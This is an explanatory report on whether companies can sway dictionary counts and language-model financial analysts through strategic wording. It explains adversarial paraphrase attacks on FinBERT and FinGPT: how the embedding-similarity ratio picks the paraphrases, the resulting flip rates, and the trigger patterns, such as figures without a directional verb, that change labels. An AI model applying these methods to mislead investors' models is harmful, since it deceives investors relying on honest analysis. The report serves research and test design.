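# Can companies still sway language-model financial analysts by choosing their words?

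## How did word choice fool dictionary counts, and what does a language model read differently?

Investors have long used software to score the words public companies use to report their results. The older method, the dictionary count, measures what share of a text's words appear on fixed lists of positive and negative terms. The newer method uses a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of writing to continue and answer text, to score, rate or forecast the company from the text. In this report, a language-model analyst is a model used this way.

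Companies write the texts that dictionary counts and language models both process, so they can choose phrasing that improves the result without changing the reported facts. This is called strategic wording. To improve a dictionary count, a company needs to do little more than swap words for synonyms. Such swaps should work less well on a language model, because it processes whole sentences. But processing whole sentences may also expose the model to influences that word lists don't register, such as a confident tone or someone else's buy recommendation.

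### Who reads company text by machine

In the United States, the main texts are filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. Companies file an annual report, the 10-K, and a quarterly one, the 10-Q. Both contain management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), where executives explain the results in their own words. Companies also publish an earnings release, the press statement that announces a quarter's figures, and hold an earnings call, whose transcript investors can feed to software. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that executives present first on a call, then analysts and investors ask questions. Tesla's call for the third quarter of 2024 lasted 72 minutes, and questions took up 43 of them. A company can polish the wording of its presentation beforehand much more than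 the wording of its answers.

Automated downloads of 10-Ks and 10-Qs rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. A download does not prove that a program scored the file, but people could hardly have read that many. In *How Analysts and Investors Use AI to Review Earnings Releases*, a note for the law firm Cooley, Romanek reports that investors now measure management's tone, flag phrases such as "supply chain disruption", extract figures and compare the wording with earlier filings.

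Language models now do some of this work. Lipsky (2026), in *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM*, reports that the asset manager Quoniam added one to an existing news-sentiment strategy, and that the upgraded system scores the forward-looking parts of news. Some teams at the hedge fund Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that do independent research, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, though the firm discourages its fundamental investment teams from letting AI form the investment thesis. Estrada (2025), in *How AI is changing earnings call analysis—and stock picks*, summarises a study by S&P Global Market Intelligence in which a strategy of buying some stocks and betting against others on language-model signals from earnings calls returned 8.4% a year, compared with 4.2% for traditional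 benchmarks.

### The dictionary count

The basic score is a fraction:

negative score = (words on the negative list) ÷ (all words in the text)

A dictionary count depends on its word list. Researchers first used the Harvard dictionary, which came from psychology and suited company reports badly. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested it on 50,115 10-Ks from 1994 to 2008 and found that 73.8% of its negative word count came from words with no negative meaning in finance, such as "tax", "cost" and "liability". In one mining company's 10-K, "mine" alone made up more than a quarter of the negative count.

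Their replacement, the Loughran-McDonald list, has 2,337 negative words. They built it by judging the most likely use of every word that occurred in at least 5% of the filings, then adding other grammatical forms of the words they chose. On average, 1.39% of the words in a 10-K were on the list, and 1.51% of those in an MD&A. Their university, the University of Notre Dame, still maintains it as the *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024), which sorts words into seven categories, including uncertain and litigious words.

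Before counting words, Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *Internet Appendix for “When is a Liability not a Liability?”*, removed graphics, exhibits and number-heavy tables from each filing, split the remaining text into runs of two or more letters, and looked each one up in a dictionary. This process discards word order and figures, so a 6% fall in revenue and a 60% fall get the same score if the words around them match.

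Take an invented passage from a quarterly report:

> Revenue declined 6% to $470 million in the third quarter. Delays at two plants accounted for most of the decline. The company expects revenue for the full year to be about 4% lower than last year. The board kept the quarterly dividend unchanged.

It has 40 words, leaving out the figures. Three of them are on the 2011 list: "declined", "delays" and "decline". The score is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. If "declined" is changed to "decreased" and "decline" to "decrease", the score drops to 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%, because neither substitute is on the list. The measured negativity falls by two-thirds, although an investor learns the same things about the company.

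The gap in the list is no oversight. Loughran and McDonald left "decrease" out because its meaning depends on its neighbour: a decrease in revenue is bad news and a decrease in costs is good news. Any list of single words has to make that kind of choice, and each choice leaves a synonym for a company to use. (The Harvard list contains all four words, so this particular swap would not have moved a Harvard count at all.)

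In a real filing the effect is more gradual. A 10,000-word MD&A with the average share of negative words contains about 151 of them. Roughly six are "decline" or "declined", and about 26 are "loss" or "losses", which have few substitutes in accounting English. To lower its score by one standard deviation, the typical spread between companies, a company would have to replace about 67 words. That would take a drafting team some effort, but it would change less than 1% of the text.

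Some users of the list weight the words instead of counting them equally. In the version that Loughran and McDonald tested, a word's weight grows only with the logarithm of how often it appears in the document and shrinks as more filings contain it. "Loss" appears in more than 90% of 10-Ks and loses over 90% of its weight, while the weight of a rare word like "aggravates" rises about eightfold. Weighting changes which words a company would benefit most from avoiding, but it doesn't stop companies from avoiding them.

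Loughran and McDonald reasoned that managers who knew of a short list of damaging words would avoid them, so they made their list long to make that harder. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, later linked a fall in measured negative tone to machine readership. Dictionary counts can also be wrong even when managers aren't trying to influence them. The program checks for a "not" before positive words but not before negative ones, and it counts "felony" as negative even in a sentence about an overturned conviction.

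### From counting words to representing them in context

A context-aware model, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, starts from the same words as a dictionary count but does not give each one a fixed value. BERT first splits a sentence into words and word fragments and assigns each piece a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage, "decreased" has the same vector wherever it occurs, apart from a marker for its position.

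The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer every piece takes in information from the others. In simplified form, the new vector for piece *i* is

h′ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ

where hⱼ is the current vector of piece *j*, V is a table of numbers fixed during training, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to one. The model computes those weights afresh for each sentence. In "costs decreased" the vector for "decreased" absorbs a good deal from "costs", and in "revenue decreased" from "revenue", so after several layers the same word has two different representations. "Declined" and "decreased", on the other hand, turn up in much the same surroundings in the training text and tend to end up with similar vectors. This is why swapping one for the other ought to matter little. The similarity is only approximate, though. In a dictionary count, a change that touches no listed word moves the score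 by exactly zero, whereas in a context-aware model almost any change of wording moves the vectors a little.

A finance-trained classifier adds a small decision rule to a language model. FinBERT, the best known, is a BERT model that its developers tuned on the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news sentences labelled by human annotators. It converts a sentence into one vector *h*, computes a score for each label (positive, neutral and negative), and picks the label with the highest score. Each score has the form w·h + b, where w and b are fixed in training. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) analyses FinBERT through the gap between the correct label's score and another label's score. A rewording that moves this gap from above zero to below zero changes the label, so a sentence whose gap is already near zero needs only a small change.

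A language-model analyst also reads words in context, but it can do much more than a classifier like FinBERT. BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces at a time, while the 10-Ks in Loughran and McDonald's sample averaged about 50,000 words, so a FinBERT user typically scores a filing in fragments and averages the labels. A current language model can take in a whole report along with written instructions, and it answers in prose. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model was asked to score the sentiment of a news article about Tesla from 1 to 5. It gave a 3 and listed its reasons: the stock had just risen 5%, but it had lost 40% over two months, and sales were falling. A classifier can't weigh evidence in writing like this or take instructions, whereas a language-model analyst receives the investor's request and the company's prose as one stream of text.

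The gain over counting is large on ordinary sentences. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) tested all three generations on 2,264 PhraseBank sentences on which the human annotators all agreed.

| Method | Type | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Loughran-McDonald | dictionary count | 64.3% |
| FinBERT-Tone | finance-trained classifier | 91.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | small general language model | 92.1% |
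| Claude Opus 4.5 | large commercial language model | 93.6% |

About 61% of the sentences were neutral, so labeling every sentence neutral would have scored within a few percentage points of the dictionary. The original FinBERT reached 97.2%, but that figure overstates its ability because *FinLlama* (2024) describes it as tuned on this same collection. More importantly, nobody had reworded these sentences to mislead a model, so a model could score well on them and still be easily misled by strategic wording.

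Bisharat and Hean also scored 221 earnings announcements from 15 large companies. The scores tracked results best when earnings had beaten or missed forecasts by a wide margin, and much less well when earnings were close to forecasts. If wording can influence the scores at all, it is probably in those close quarters.

### Kinds of influence

Studies of "manipulated" financial text often change several things at once. The table applies each kind of change to the invented company above.

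| Kind of influence | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym swapping | single words | "declined" becomes "decreased" |
| Adversarial paraphrase | the whole sentence, in a version selected because it changes the model's output | "Third-quarter revenue came to $470 million, a decrease of 6%" |
| Framing | the light in which the same fact appears | "The company kept 94% of its revenue" |
| Stated opinion | somebody's verdict enters the text | "Our analysts rate the shares a buy" |
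| Fabricated claim | an invented fact enters the text | "A new customer has signed a $200 million contract", when no such contract exists |

Synonym swaps, paraphrases and framing can all be fact-preserving rewrites, which keep every figure, event, commitment and degree of certainty. If such a rewrite changes the model's verdict by more than it ordinarily varies from run to run, the wording caused the change. A fabricated claim is different, because a model that raises its forecast after reading about a made-up $200 million contract is responding sensibly to false information, as a human analyst who trusted the document would. A stated opinion falls in between. A professional's buy rating carries some information, but the model may herd, meaning that it repeats the rating instead of weighing the evidence. *Fin-Bias* (2026) measures herding on 8,868 analyst reports by comparing the ratings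 a model gives when the analyst's rating is present, absent and deliberately falsified.

Even in simple cases, it can be hard to tell whether a rewrite changes only the wording or also the content. In *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, a blog post about attacks on FinBERT-type models, tommijohnsen gives an example. A model can label a sentence positive when it says that profit rose 10 percent to €566 million from €515 million, but neutral when it says only that profit rose to €566 million from €515 million. The post calls the information identical. A reader can work out the 10 percent, but the second sentence no longer states it, so by a strict standard the rewrite has dropped a figure.

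### Two expectations

A model that understands context might be expected to be harder to fool with word choice. If it represents "declined" and "decreased" almost identically, and also processes the 6% next to them, a company gains nothing by swapping one word for the other. The best-known support is Leippold (2023), *Sentiment Spin*, which used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite PhraseBank sentences to get past keyword methods. The paper reports that rewritten negative sentences fooled dictionaries close to 99% of the time, while context-aware approaches like BERT stayed robust.

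The rival expectation is that reading context replaces one narrow weakness with several broader ones. A dictionary count responds only to listed words, so a company can easily fool it by changing those words but not in most other ways, such as reordering the text. A language model's output can depend on every word, the order of the paragraphs, who seems to be speaking and how sure they sound. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes a University of Chicago class in which Bradford Levy's students try to get better verdicts from AI models by moving sections of a 10-K around, without being allowed to change any words. Order can matter because some models are less likely to pick up material in the middle of a document.

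Leippold's later work also supports this. *Battle of Transformers* (Leippold and Turetken, 2024) used GPT-4o to paraphrase financial sentences while keeping their meaning, which changed the labels that both FinBERT and FinGPT, an open language model adapted to finance, gave to a substantial share of them. This is compatible with the 2023 finding that BERT-type models withstood rewritten text, because those rewrites were designed to fool dictionaries. The 2024 paraphrases targeted the context-aware models themselves, which is a harder and more relevant test.

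The test also favoured the attacker. Leippold and Turetken's method is "white-box", meaning that it uses the inner workings of the target model, which a company cannot see in an investor's system. A company may not need that access, though. Investors use ChatGPT and Claude on filings, according to Bloomberg Government, and a company can put its own draft through the same products and revise it until the answer improves. But it cannot easily hide the figures. Leippold and Turetken worked with short items such as single sentences and tweets, where the wording is a large part of what a model has to go on, while an analyst model with the full report also has the revenue table.

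## How can a test tell the effect of wording from a change of meaning or from noise?

The standard way to check whether wording affects a language-model analyst is a paired test. A researcher rewrites a company text in a way meant to keep the facts the same, then has the same model score both versions under the same instructions. This is meant to isolate the effect of phrasing, but the scores can also differ because the rewrite changed the meaning or because the model's answers vary by chance, as they often do even on identical text.

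### Flip rate and signed shift

Suppose the test covers N texts, and call the original of each one xᵢ and its rewrite x′ᵢ. If the model gives a label y, such as buy, hold or sell, the simplest measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = (number of texts where y(x′ᵢ) differs from y(xᵢ)) ÷ N

Leippold and Turetken's result for paraphrased sentences, a share of changed labels, is a flip rate. If the model gives a number s instead, such as a sentiment score or an earnings forecast, the test can also measure the average signed shift:

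average signed shift = (1/N) Σᵢ [s(x′ᵢ) − s(xᵢ)]

Here a rise counts as positive and a fall as negative, so the two cancel out.

Strategic wording works only if the signed shift is in the company's favor. If a new writing style turns 10 holds into buys and 10 buys into holds out of every 100 recommendations, the flip rate is 20%, but a company that adopted the style in all its reports would gain nothing on average. The model's user should worry about this instability, but the company can't use it to get better ratings.

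A company that can test drafts on the investor's model could still profit from instability by keeping whichever draft scores best. But part of the winning draft's lead would be luck. Suppose a company writes 20 equally good drafts, and each draft's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the 20 will score about 0.19 above the average draft, and that lead will vanish when the investor runs the model again. A fair test of an adversarial paraphrase therefore uses one set of runs to select the paraphrase and another to measure its effect.

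The flip rate can also miss a real shift. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, worked with scientific claims, not company reports. They had 11 open models judge ten times each whether a table or figure supported a claim, and used the share of "support" answers as the score. Rewriting the claims in a more cautious tone raised that share in all 11 models, by 0.02 to 0.09 where the evidence actually refuted the claim. Accuracy barely moved in most of them, because the share usually sat near 0 or 1 and a small push did not carry it past the halfway mark. (Rewrites meant to impress reviewers lowered the share on well-supported claims in six of the models, so polish does not always help the writer.)

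Whether a shift of that size matters depends on how the investor uses the output. A fund that ranks hundreds of companies by score may trade differently after a shift of 0.03, but one that acts only on a buy or sell label won't unless the company's score was already near the cutoff between labels.

### Repeat runs and neutral paraphrases

To measure noise, a researcher gives the model the unchanged text again and counts how often the answer changes. Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely word and give exactly the same answer each time, but in practice its answers sometimes vary. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), which tested models on financial tasks, found that two small models were perfectly consistent at temperature zero, while a much larger one,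 GPT-OSS-120B, was only 12.5% consistent.

However, a model's size doesn't reliably predict how noisy it is. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Small models typically answered only 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, and medium-sized models were much more consistent. Both results can be right, since the tasks were different, but researchers have to measure the noise of the model they are testing.

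Averages are steadier than single answers. *QuantEval* (2026) ran three commercial models on its financial questions three times each, and their overall scores varied by less than half a percentage point. Individual answers may still have changed, since random changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For the same reason, noise tends to cancel out in a signed shift, but it inflates a flip rate, which counts changes in either direction.

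A repeat run is not enough, because a model may respond to any rewording. The second control is a neutral paraphrase, which rewords the text without trying to improve the verdict. *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats repeated answers to one input and answers to paraphrased inputs as separate ways of testing consistency, and a medical example shows why a wording test needs both. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

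They then revisited an earlier study of how two Llama models make treatment decisions. The study tested four kinds of edit, such as removing the patient's gender or adding colourful language, on three decisions, giving 24 combinations across the two models. In 14 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than repeat runs did. In only two of those 14 did the edit's effect also stand out from that of a neutral paraphrase.

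The control paraphrase must change about as much text as the rewrite under test. On one of the treatment questions, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of word pieces changed by neutral paraphrases rose from 5% to 60%. If a strategic rewrite replaces half of an earnings release and the control replaces one word in twenty, the rewrite will seem to have a strong effect just because it changes more text.

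This comparison is demanding and can miss real effects. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning raises the threshold the strategic rewrite has to exceed, so a rewrite that falls short may still have some effect. To check that their method could detect an effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model's answer flipped 87% of the time and the larger model's 96%. A finance test could do the same by changing a 6% fall in revenue to a 6% rise and checking that the score moves.

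The method also detects effects that rarely change a model's answer. Changing a biography from male to female lowered one model's odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" by roughly 40%, but the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for a paraphrase. The model assigned such high probability to most of its answers that even a large change in the odds rarely produced a different one.

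### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has a model label 200 passages from earnings releases as favourable or unfavourable, then label a second text for each passage.

| Second text | Labels that change | Become favourable | Become unfavourable | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same passage again | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6% |
| A neutral paraphrase | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12% |
| A strategic rewrite | 36 | 23 | 13 | 18% |

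The researcher could truthfully announce that strategic wording changed 18% of the verdicts. But 6% change when the text stays the same, which leaves 12 percentage points. A neutral paraphrase of the same size accounts for 6 of those, so only 6 points are left for the strategic wording. (The paraphrase's 12% already includes the run-to-run noise, so subtracting both control figures from the 18% would count the noise twice.)

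The company's net gain is smaller still. With the rewrite, it gains 23 favourable verdicts and loses 13, a net gain of 10 in 200, or 5 percentage points. The neutral paraphrase produces no net gain. Even the 5 points are uncertain because only 36 verdicts changed, and a fair coin tossed 36 times comes up heads at least 23 times in about 7% of attempts. The same proportions in 2,000 passages would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

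### When a rewrite changes the claim

Neither control helps if the rewrite makes a different claim from the original. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues ways this happens. Its test set, RFC-BENCH, contains 1,826 pairs of financial news paragraphs. Each pair has an original from Yahoo Finance and a version that GPT-4.1 altered in one of four ways. The changes in meaning are deliberate, because the paper tests whether models can spot misinformation.

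| Manipulation | Original | Altered version | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional flipping | A stock rose 5% | It fell 5% | the event |
| Numerical perturbation | Revenue grew 8% | Revenue grew 28% | the figure |
| Sentiment amplification | A policy may squeeze margins and possibly lead to losses | The policy puts the company at risk of a bankruptcy crisis | the severity of the outcome |
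| Causal distortion | New tariffs reduced profits | Dearer raw materials reduced profits | the explanation |

A false growth figure clearly changes the meaning, but sentiment amplification is easier to mistake for a change of wording because it is meant to intensify the tone while keeping the facts. In the example, it also changes the claim. A company can lose money for a year and still pay its debts, whereas a company facing bankruptcy may not be able to. A model that lowers its score after this edit is responding to the more serious claim, not to the wording.

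A sentiment check can miss a change of meaning. Jiang and colleagues used FinBERT to check that each amplified paragraph stayed positive or negative like its original, but a paragraph that turned possible losses into possible bankruptcy could pass because both are negative. Human reviewers also had the most difficulty with amplified paragraphs. In a spot check, a financial expert passed 38 of 47 (81%), compared with 93% to 96% for the other three types.

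Language models can help with the checking if they receive both versions. The 14 models in the study did little better than guess when given one paragraph and asked whether it was genuine, and the best was right 53.6% of the time. Given the original and altered versions together, the best model correctly named the type of manipulation in 97.7% of cases. But sorting known alterations into four types is easier than confirming that nothing has changed, so a model could still miss a subtle alteration.

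Many changes of meaning are subtle. The invented company from earlier blamed most of its falling revenue on delays at two plants. If a rewrite calls them "temporary delays", it adds a claim that they will end. The company also expected full-year revenue to be about 4% lower. "Up to 4% lower" keeps the figure but turns the company's best estimate into its worst case. A careful researcher would compare the two versions item by item and reject any rewrite that adds or changes a claim.

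People will still disagree about whether some rewrites keep the original meaning. Four researchers checked 282 of the rewritten scientific claims in the study by Wu and colleagues and judged that 81.8% kept their meaning, but they often disagreed about which ones did not. A common fault was changing "30%" to "roughly 30%", which makes a claim harder to prove wrong. The shifts remained when the team repeated its analysis without rewrites that added such hedges before numbers. The same check would be sensible in finance tests, because a result that depends on doubtful rewrites is weak evidence about wording.

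### How much scores move when the company's text stays the same

An investor's own instructions can change a model's assessment of a company. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score the same earnings-call transcripts under two sets of instructions. The transcripts came from S&P 500 companies from 2022 to 2024, and the scores ranged from −1 to 1. The only difference between the instructions was a sentence in one set telling the model that the score would later help to predict the company's monthly stock return.

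The test of whether the sentence mattered was a simulated trading strategy that each month bought the fifth of companies with the highest scores and bet against the fifth with the lowest.

| Period | Return per month, purpose stated | Return per month, purpose not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff (October 2023) | 1.552% | 1.069% |
| After the cutoff | 2.269% | 2.239% |

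The sentence stating the purpose improved the results only for months that the model's training data covered. If it had made the model better at judging transcripts, the advantage should have continued after the training cutoff. The sentence seems to have led the model to draw on what it had learned about later events.

A test on First Republic Bank, which regulators seized on May 1, 2023, shows this happening. The more capable GPT-5 scored the bank's sentiment for April 2023 at 0.3 without the stated purpose and −0.55 with it. With the purpose stated, its written reasoning also mentioned the coming failure. This is one pair of answers, so some of the gap could be noise, but the reference to May 1 is hard to explain as noise.

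The effect was also hard to remove. An earlier exchange in the same conversation about whether sentiment scores predict returns had about as much effect as the explicit sentence. Telling the model to discount hindsight reduced the effect by about 45%. Cao and colleagues found the same overall pattern with Google's Gemini 2.5.

A paired test should score both versions in fresh conversations with identical instructions, preferably using texts published after the model's training data ends. If the model remembers that a bank failed, kinder wording in the bank's earnings call may barely change its score, and the test will understate how much wording can affect the score of a company whose future is still unknown. The return figures can't be compared directly with a wording effect, because they show that the ranking of companies changed but not how many points a typical score moved.

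*When Machines Disagree* (Cheng, Hu and Li, 2026) compared how models from six providers rated the same 133,867 news headlines about US companies from 2023 and 2024. Each model received the same request at temperature zero, which was to label the likely effect on the share price as good, bad or unknown, and to score it from 0 to 100, for the next day, week and month. The standard deviation across providers averaged 8.4 points for the next day, 14.6 for the next week and 8.3 for the next month. Across all the study's measures, including the labels, the spread was between 12% and 39% of the average value.

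One headline was about the cinema chain AMC selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and switching to a licensing deal. OpenAI's service and Microsoft's Azure service both ran the same model, GPT-4o-mini, but OpenAI's gave the headline a next-day score of 40 and labelled it bad, while Microsoft's gave it 70 and labelled it good. Cheng and colleagues attribute such differences to the services' hidden instructions, hosting and processing of the output.

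They argue that the disagreement in general is systematic, because models that chose the same label also gave more similar reasons than models that chose different ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that has labelled a headline bad will naturally then give a negative reason, even if the label was partly due to chance, which temperature zero doesn't rule out. The models were also small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and a headline gives a model little information. Frontier models given a full report may well agree more.

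A wording effect smaller than this 8-point disagreement between models can still matter. An investor normally scores all companies with one model, so if a certain style reliably adds 3 points in that model, the company using it moves up the ranking, whatever scores other models would give. To judge whether a wording effect is real, a researcher compares it with the noise within a model. Because models disagree, the effect may not carry over to an investor who uses a different one, and a researcher can find out only by testing several. For the same reason, a company can learn only so much by trying a draft on a public chatbot, and even the same model may score the draft differently inside the investor's system.

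## Can rewording a sentence still flip its sentiment score?

Most tests of rewording in finance use single sentences and finance-trained classifiers. It is fairly easy to check whether a single reworded sentence still makes the same claim. A classifier like FinBERT also gives the same sentence the same label every time, so a flip can't be random variation between runs. But an investor may use a much larger model than FinBERT and may give it a whole report.

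### From word lists to context-aware models

In a 2023 paper, *Sentiment Spin*, GPT-3's rewrites fooled dictionary counts close to 99% of the time but did not fool BERT-type models. *Sentiment Spin* notes that dictionaries were still widely used because keyword methods seem transparent and easy to explain. That transparency also makes them easy to beat, since anyone can look up the list, avoid its words and check the new score before publishing.

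Those rewrites targeted word lists, so the experiment did not test what happens when someone searches for the wording that a context-aware model handles worst.

### How the paraphrase attack works

Leippold and Turetken ran that search in a working paper of November 2024, which the *Journal of Banking & Finance* published in 2026. A review by tommijohnsen describes the procedure. For each sentence, GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases that keep the meaning and the facts. Each paraphrase then gets a score:

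selection score = (similarity to the original according to GPT-4o) ÷ (similarity to the original according to the target model)

Similarity here is computed from the vectors a model assigns to the two sentences, and it is close to 1 when the vectors point in almost the same direction. Suppose one paraphrase has a similarity of 0.95 using GPT-4o's vectors and 0.90 using FinBERT's, while another has 0.94 and 0.70. The ratios are 1.06 and 1.34, so the method ranks the second paraphrase higher. Its vector is nearly the same as the original's in GPT-4o but rather different in FinBERT.

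GPT-4o then checks whether the chosen paraphrase keeps the original's sentiment. It checks only the three highest-scoring candidates for each sentence, because checking more added almost nothing.

Accounts of the method differ on how much access to the target model it needs. Leippold and Turetken call it white-box, and so does Can Türetken (2024) in a master's thesis on the same approach, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*. But tommijohnsen calls it a pure black-box attack, which would mean the attacker sees only the model's answers.

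The method is white-box because the lower half of the score in its formula comes from the target model's own vectors. But it needs less information than many white-box attacks. It doesn't use gradients, which measure how each part of the input affects the output, and according to the thesis, it doesn't need the correct labels either.

This requirement is easy to meet for FinBERT and FinGPT, because anyone can download them and extract the vectors. Users can't extract vectors from a commercial chatbot that returns only text.

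### How often the labels flip

Leippold and Turetken used three public collections: the PhraseBank, Twitter Financial News Sentiment, which contains tweets, and SEntFiN, which contains financial news. tommijohnsen gives these flip rates:

| Collection | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | low forties |
| SEntFiN | 50% | low forties |

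On the PhraseBank, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. The rates for tweets and news matter more to an investor, because FinBERT's developers tuned it on the PhraseBank, whereas a company's next earnings release will be new to it.

The accuracy figures are consistent with the flip rates. For accuracy to fall by 26.2 percentage points, at least 26.2% of the sentences must have changed label. The flip rate was 30%, which leaves a little room for changes that didn't make a right answer wrong. FinGPT's 20.7-point loss is likewise consistent with its 22% flip rate. FinBERT's starting accuracy also exactly matches what Bisharat and Hean found on sentences whose annotators all agreed. The investment newsletter klementoninvesting gives rounder averages for the financial GPT model across the three collections, with about 40% of labels changed and accuracy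 down by about 20%.

A later study partly repeated the attack. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* used Leippold and Turetken's method to generate paraphrases of 185 PhraseBank sentences that FinBERT had labelled correctly, and used a small public model to judge whether each paraphrase was close enough to the original. The share of sentences with at least one successful paraphrase depended heavily on how many there were to choose from:

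| Paraphrases available per sentence | Sentences that could be flipped |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 11% |
| 25 | about 31% |
| All that passed the filter (median 35) | about 39% |

The 31% is close to Leippold and Turetken's 30%, although the two studies chose among the paraphrases differently. Four paraphrases together flip only 11% of sentences, so a single paraphrase picked at random flips fewer than that. Most of the 30% therefore comes from searching for a paraphrase that flips the score, and a company that only polishes its prose should expect a much smaller effect on FinBERT.

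A more direct search might do better than 30%. The selection score is higher for paraphrases that move FinBERT's vector further in any direction, but the label changes only if the vector crosses the boundary to another label. In the later study, the furthest that paraphrasing could move the vector was typically about 30 times the furthest it could move it towards that boundary, measured in squared distance. Much of the movement that raises the score therefore doesn't help change the label. An attacker who checked the model's label for each paraphrase would reduce this problem, and wouldn't need the model's vectors.

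The estimate could also be too high if some paraphrases changed the meaning of the original sentences. GPT-4o both wrote and approved the paraphrases, so it could have missed errors it tends to make. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a small human check of PhraseBank examples rewritten by a paraphrasing model trained to fool classifiers. The correct label stayed the same in 59% of that model's rewrites and in 50% of those from the strongest rival attack. Before that training, the model kept the correct label every time but fooled classifiers only about an eighth as often.

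Some attacks succeed because they change what the sentence means, and the classifier is right to change its label. If only 59% of FinBERT's flips came from rewordings that kept the meaning, its 30% flip rate would fall to about 18%. The actual drop is probably smaller, because GPT-4o's sentiment check should have removed the worst cases. Still, it is safer to treat the flip rates as upper estimates of what this particular search achieved by wording alone.

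### Three weaknesses

Leippold and Turetken found three recurring patterns in the successful attacks. The sentence pairs below are adapted from tommijohnsen's account of them.

| Pattern | Before | After | Typical change of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures without a directional verb | Operating profit rose to €566 million from €515 million. | Operating profit reached €566 million, compared with €515 million. | positive to neutral |
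| Falling losses | The company narrowed its net loss. | The company's net loss fell. | positive to negative |
| A single trigger word | Sales should be between €950 million and €1 billion. | Sales should fall between €950 million and €1 billion. | neutral to negative |

Both versions of the profit example contain the two figures, and a person sees at once that the second is lower. The classifiers depend on words such as "rose", "up" and "down", and without one they often miss the comparison.

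This is the pattern a company with bad news could use most easily. The invented company from earlier could replace "Revenue declined 6% to $470 million" with "Revenue came to $470 million, compared with $500 million". Investors would have both revenue figures, but a classifier that relies on the verb might move the sentence from negative to neutral. A rewrite that strictly preserved the facts would also have to keep the 6%, and that might restore the negative label.

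The mistake about falling losses is more surprising, because context-aware models should be good at telling a good decrease from a bad one. FinBERT can combine "fell" with "loss", but in these sentences "fell" still makes a negative label more likely. A likely reason is that the PhraseBank has only about 5,000 sentences, and few of them can be about shrinking losses. A company gains from this only by writing that its loss "narrowed" rather than "fell", which most would do anyway.

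The trigger-word example is more of a hazard for companies than an opportunity. Nobody in investor relations would choose "fall between" to improve a score, and a hurried human reader might also misread it. But the example shows that one word can outweigh the rest of a sentence, even in a model whose main advantage over a dictionary is that it considers context.

### Why a flip to neutral costs a trader less

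The two models also fail in different directions. FinGPT's labels mostly shift to neutral. Under attack, 35% of its positive labels on tweets and 36% on SEntFiN became neutral, while changes from positive to negative stayed below 11%. FinBERT's changes between positive and neutral were roughly balanced, but on the PhraseBank more than 20% were changes from positive to negative.

tommijohnsen argues that this matters more to a trader than the flip rate does. Suppose a fund buys a stock after a positive label, bets against it after a negative one, and does nothing after a neutral one. The news is good and the stock rises 2%. With the correct label, the fund earns 2%. A flip to neutral means that it earns nothing, so the error costs 2%. A flip to negative means that it loses 2%, and the error costs 4%.

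Now suppose the fund follows 100 such stocks and the model flips 30 of the labels. If all 30 become neutral, the average return falls from 2% to 1.4%. If 15 become neutral and 15 negative, it falls to 1.1%. The flip rate is 30% in both cases, but the return falls one and a half times as much in the second.

The thesis by Can Türetken uses mean absolute error, which can partly distinguish a flip to neutral from a flip to the opposite label. If the labels are −1, 0 and 1, the first counts as an error of 1 and the second as an error of 2. The error reached 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT.

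The argument about cost holds only if a neutral label means having no position. If reworded bad news is labeled neutral, a fund that already owns the stock and sells only on a negative label will keep it and take the whole loss when the price falls.

A company would most want to flip its negative sentences to neutral. If FinBERT labels 10 sentences in a 40-sentence earnings release positive, 6 negative and the rest neutral, an investor who averages the labels gets a score of (10 − 6) ÷ 40, or 0.10. Turning two of the negative sentences neutral raises the score to 0.15 without changing any label from negative to positive.

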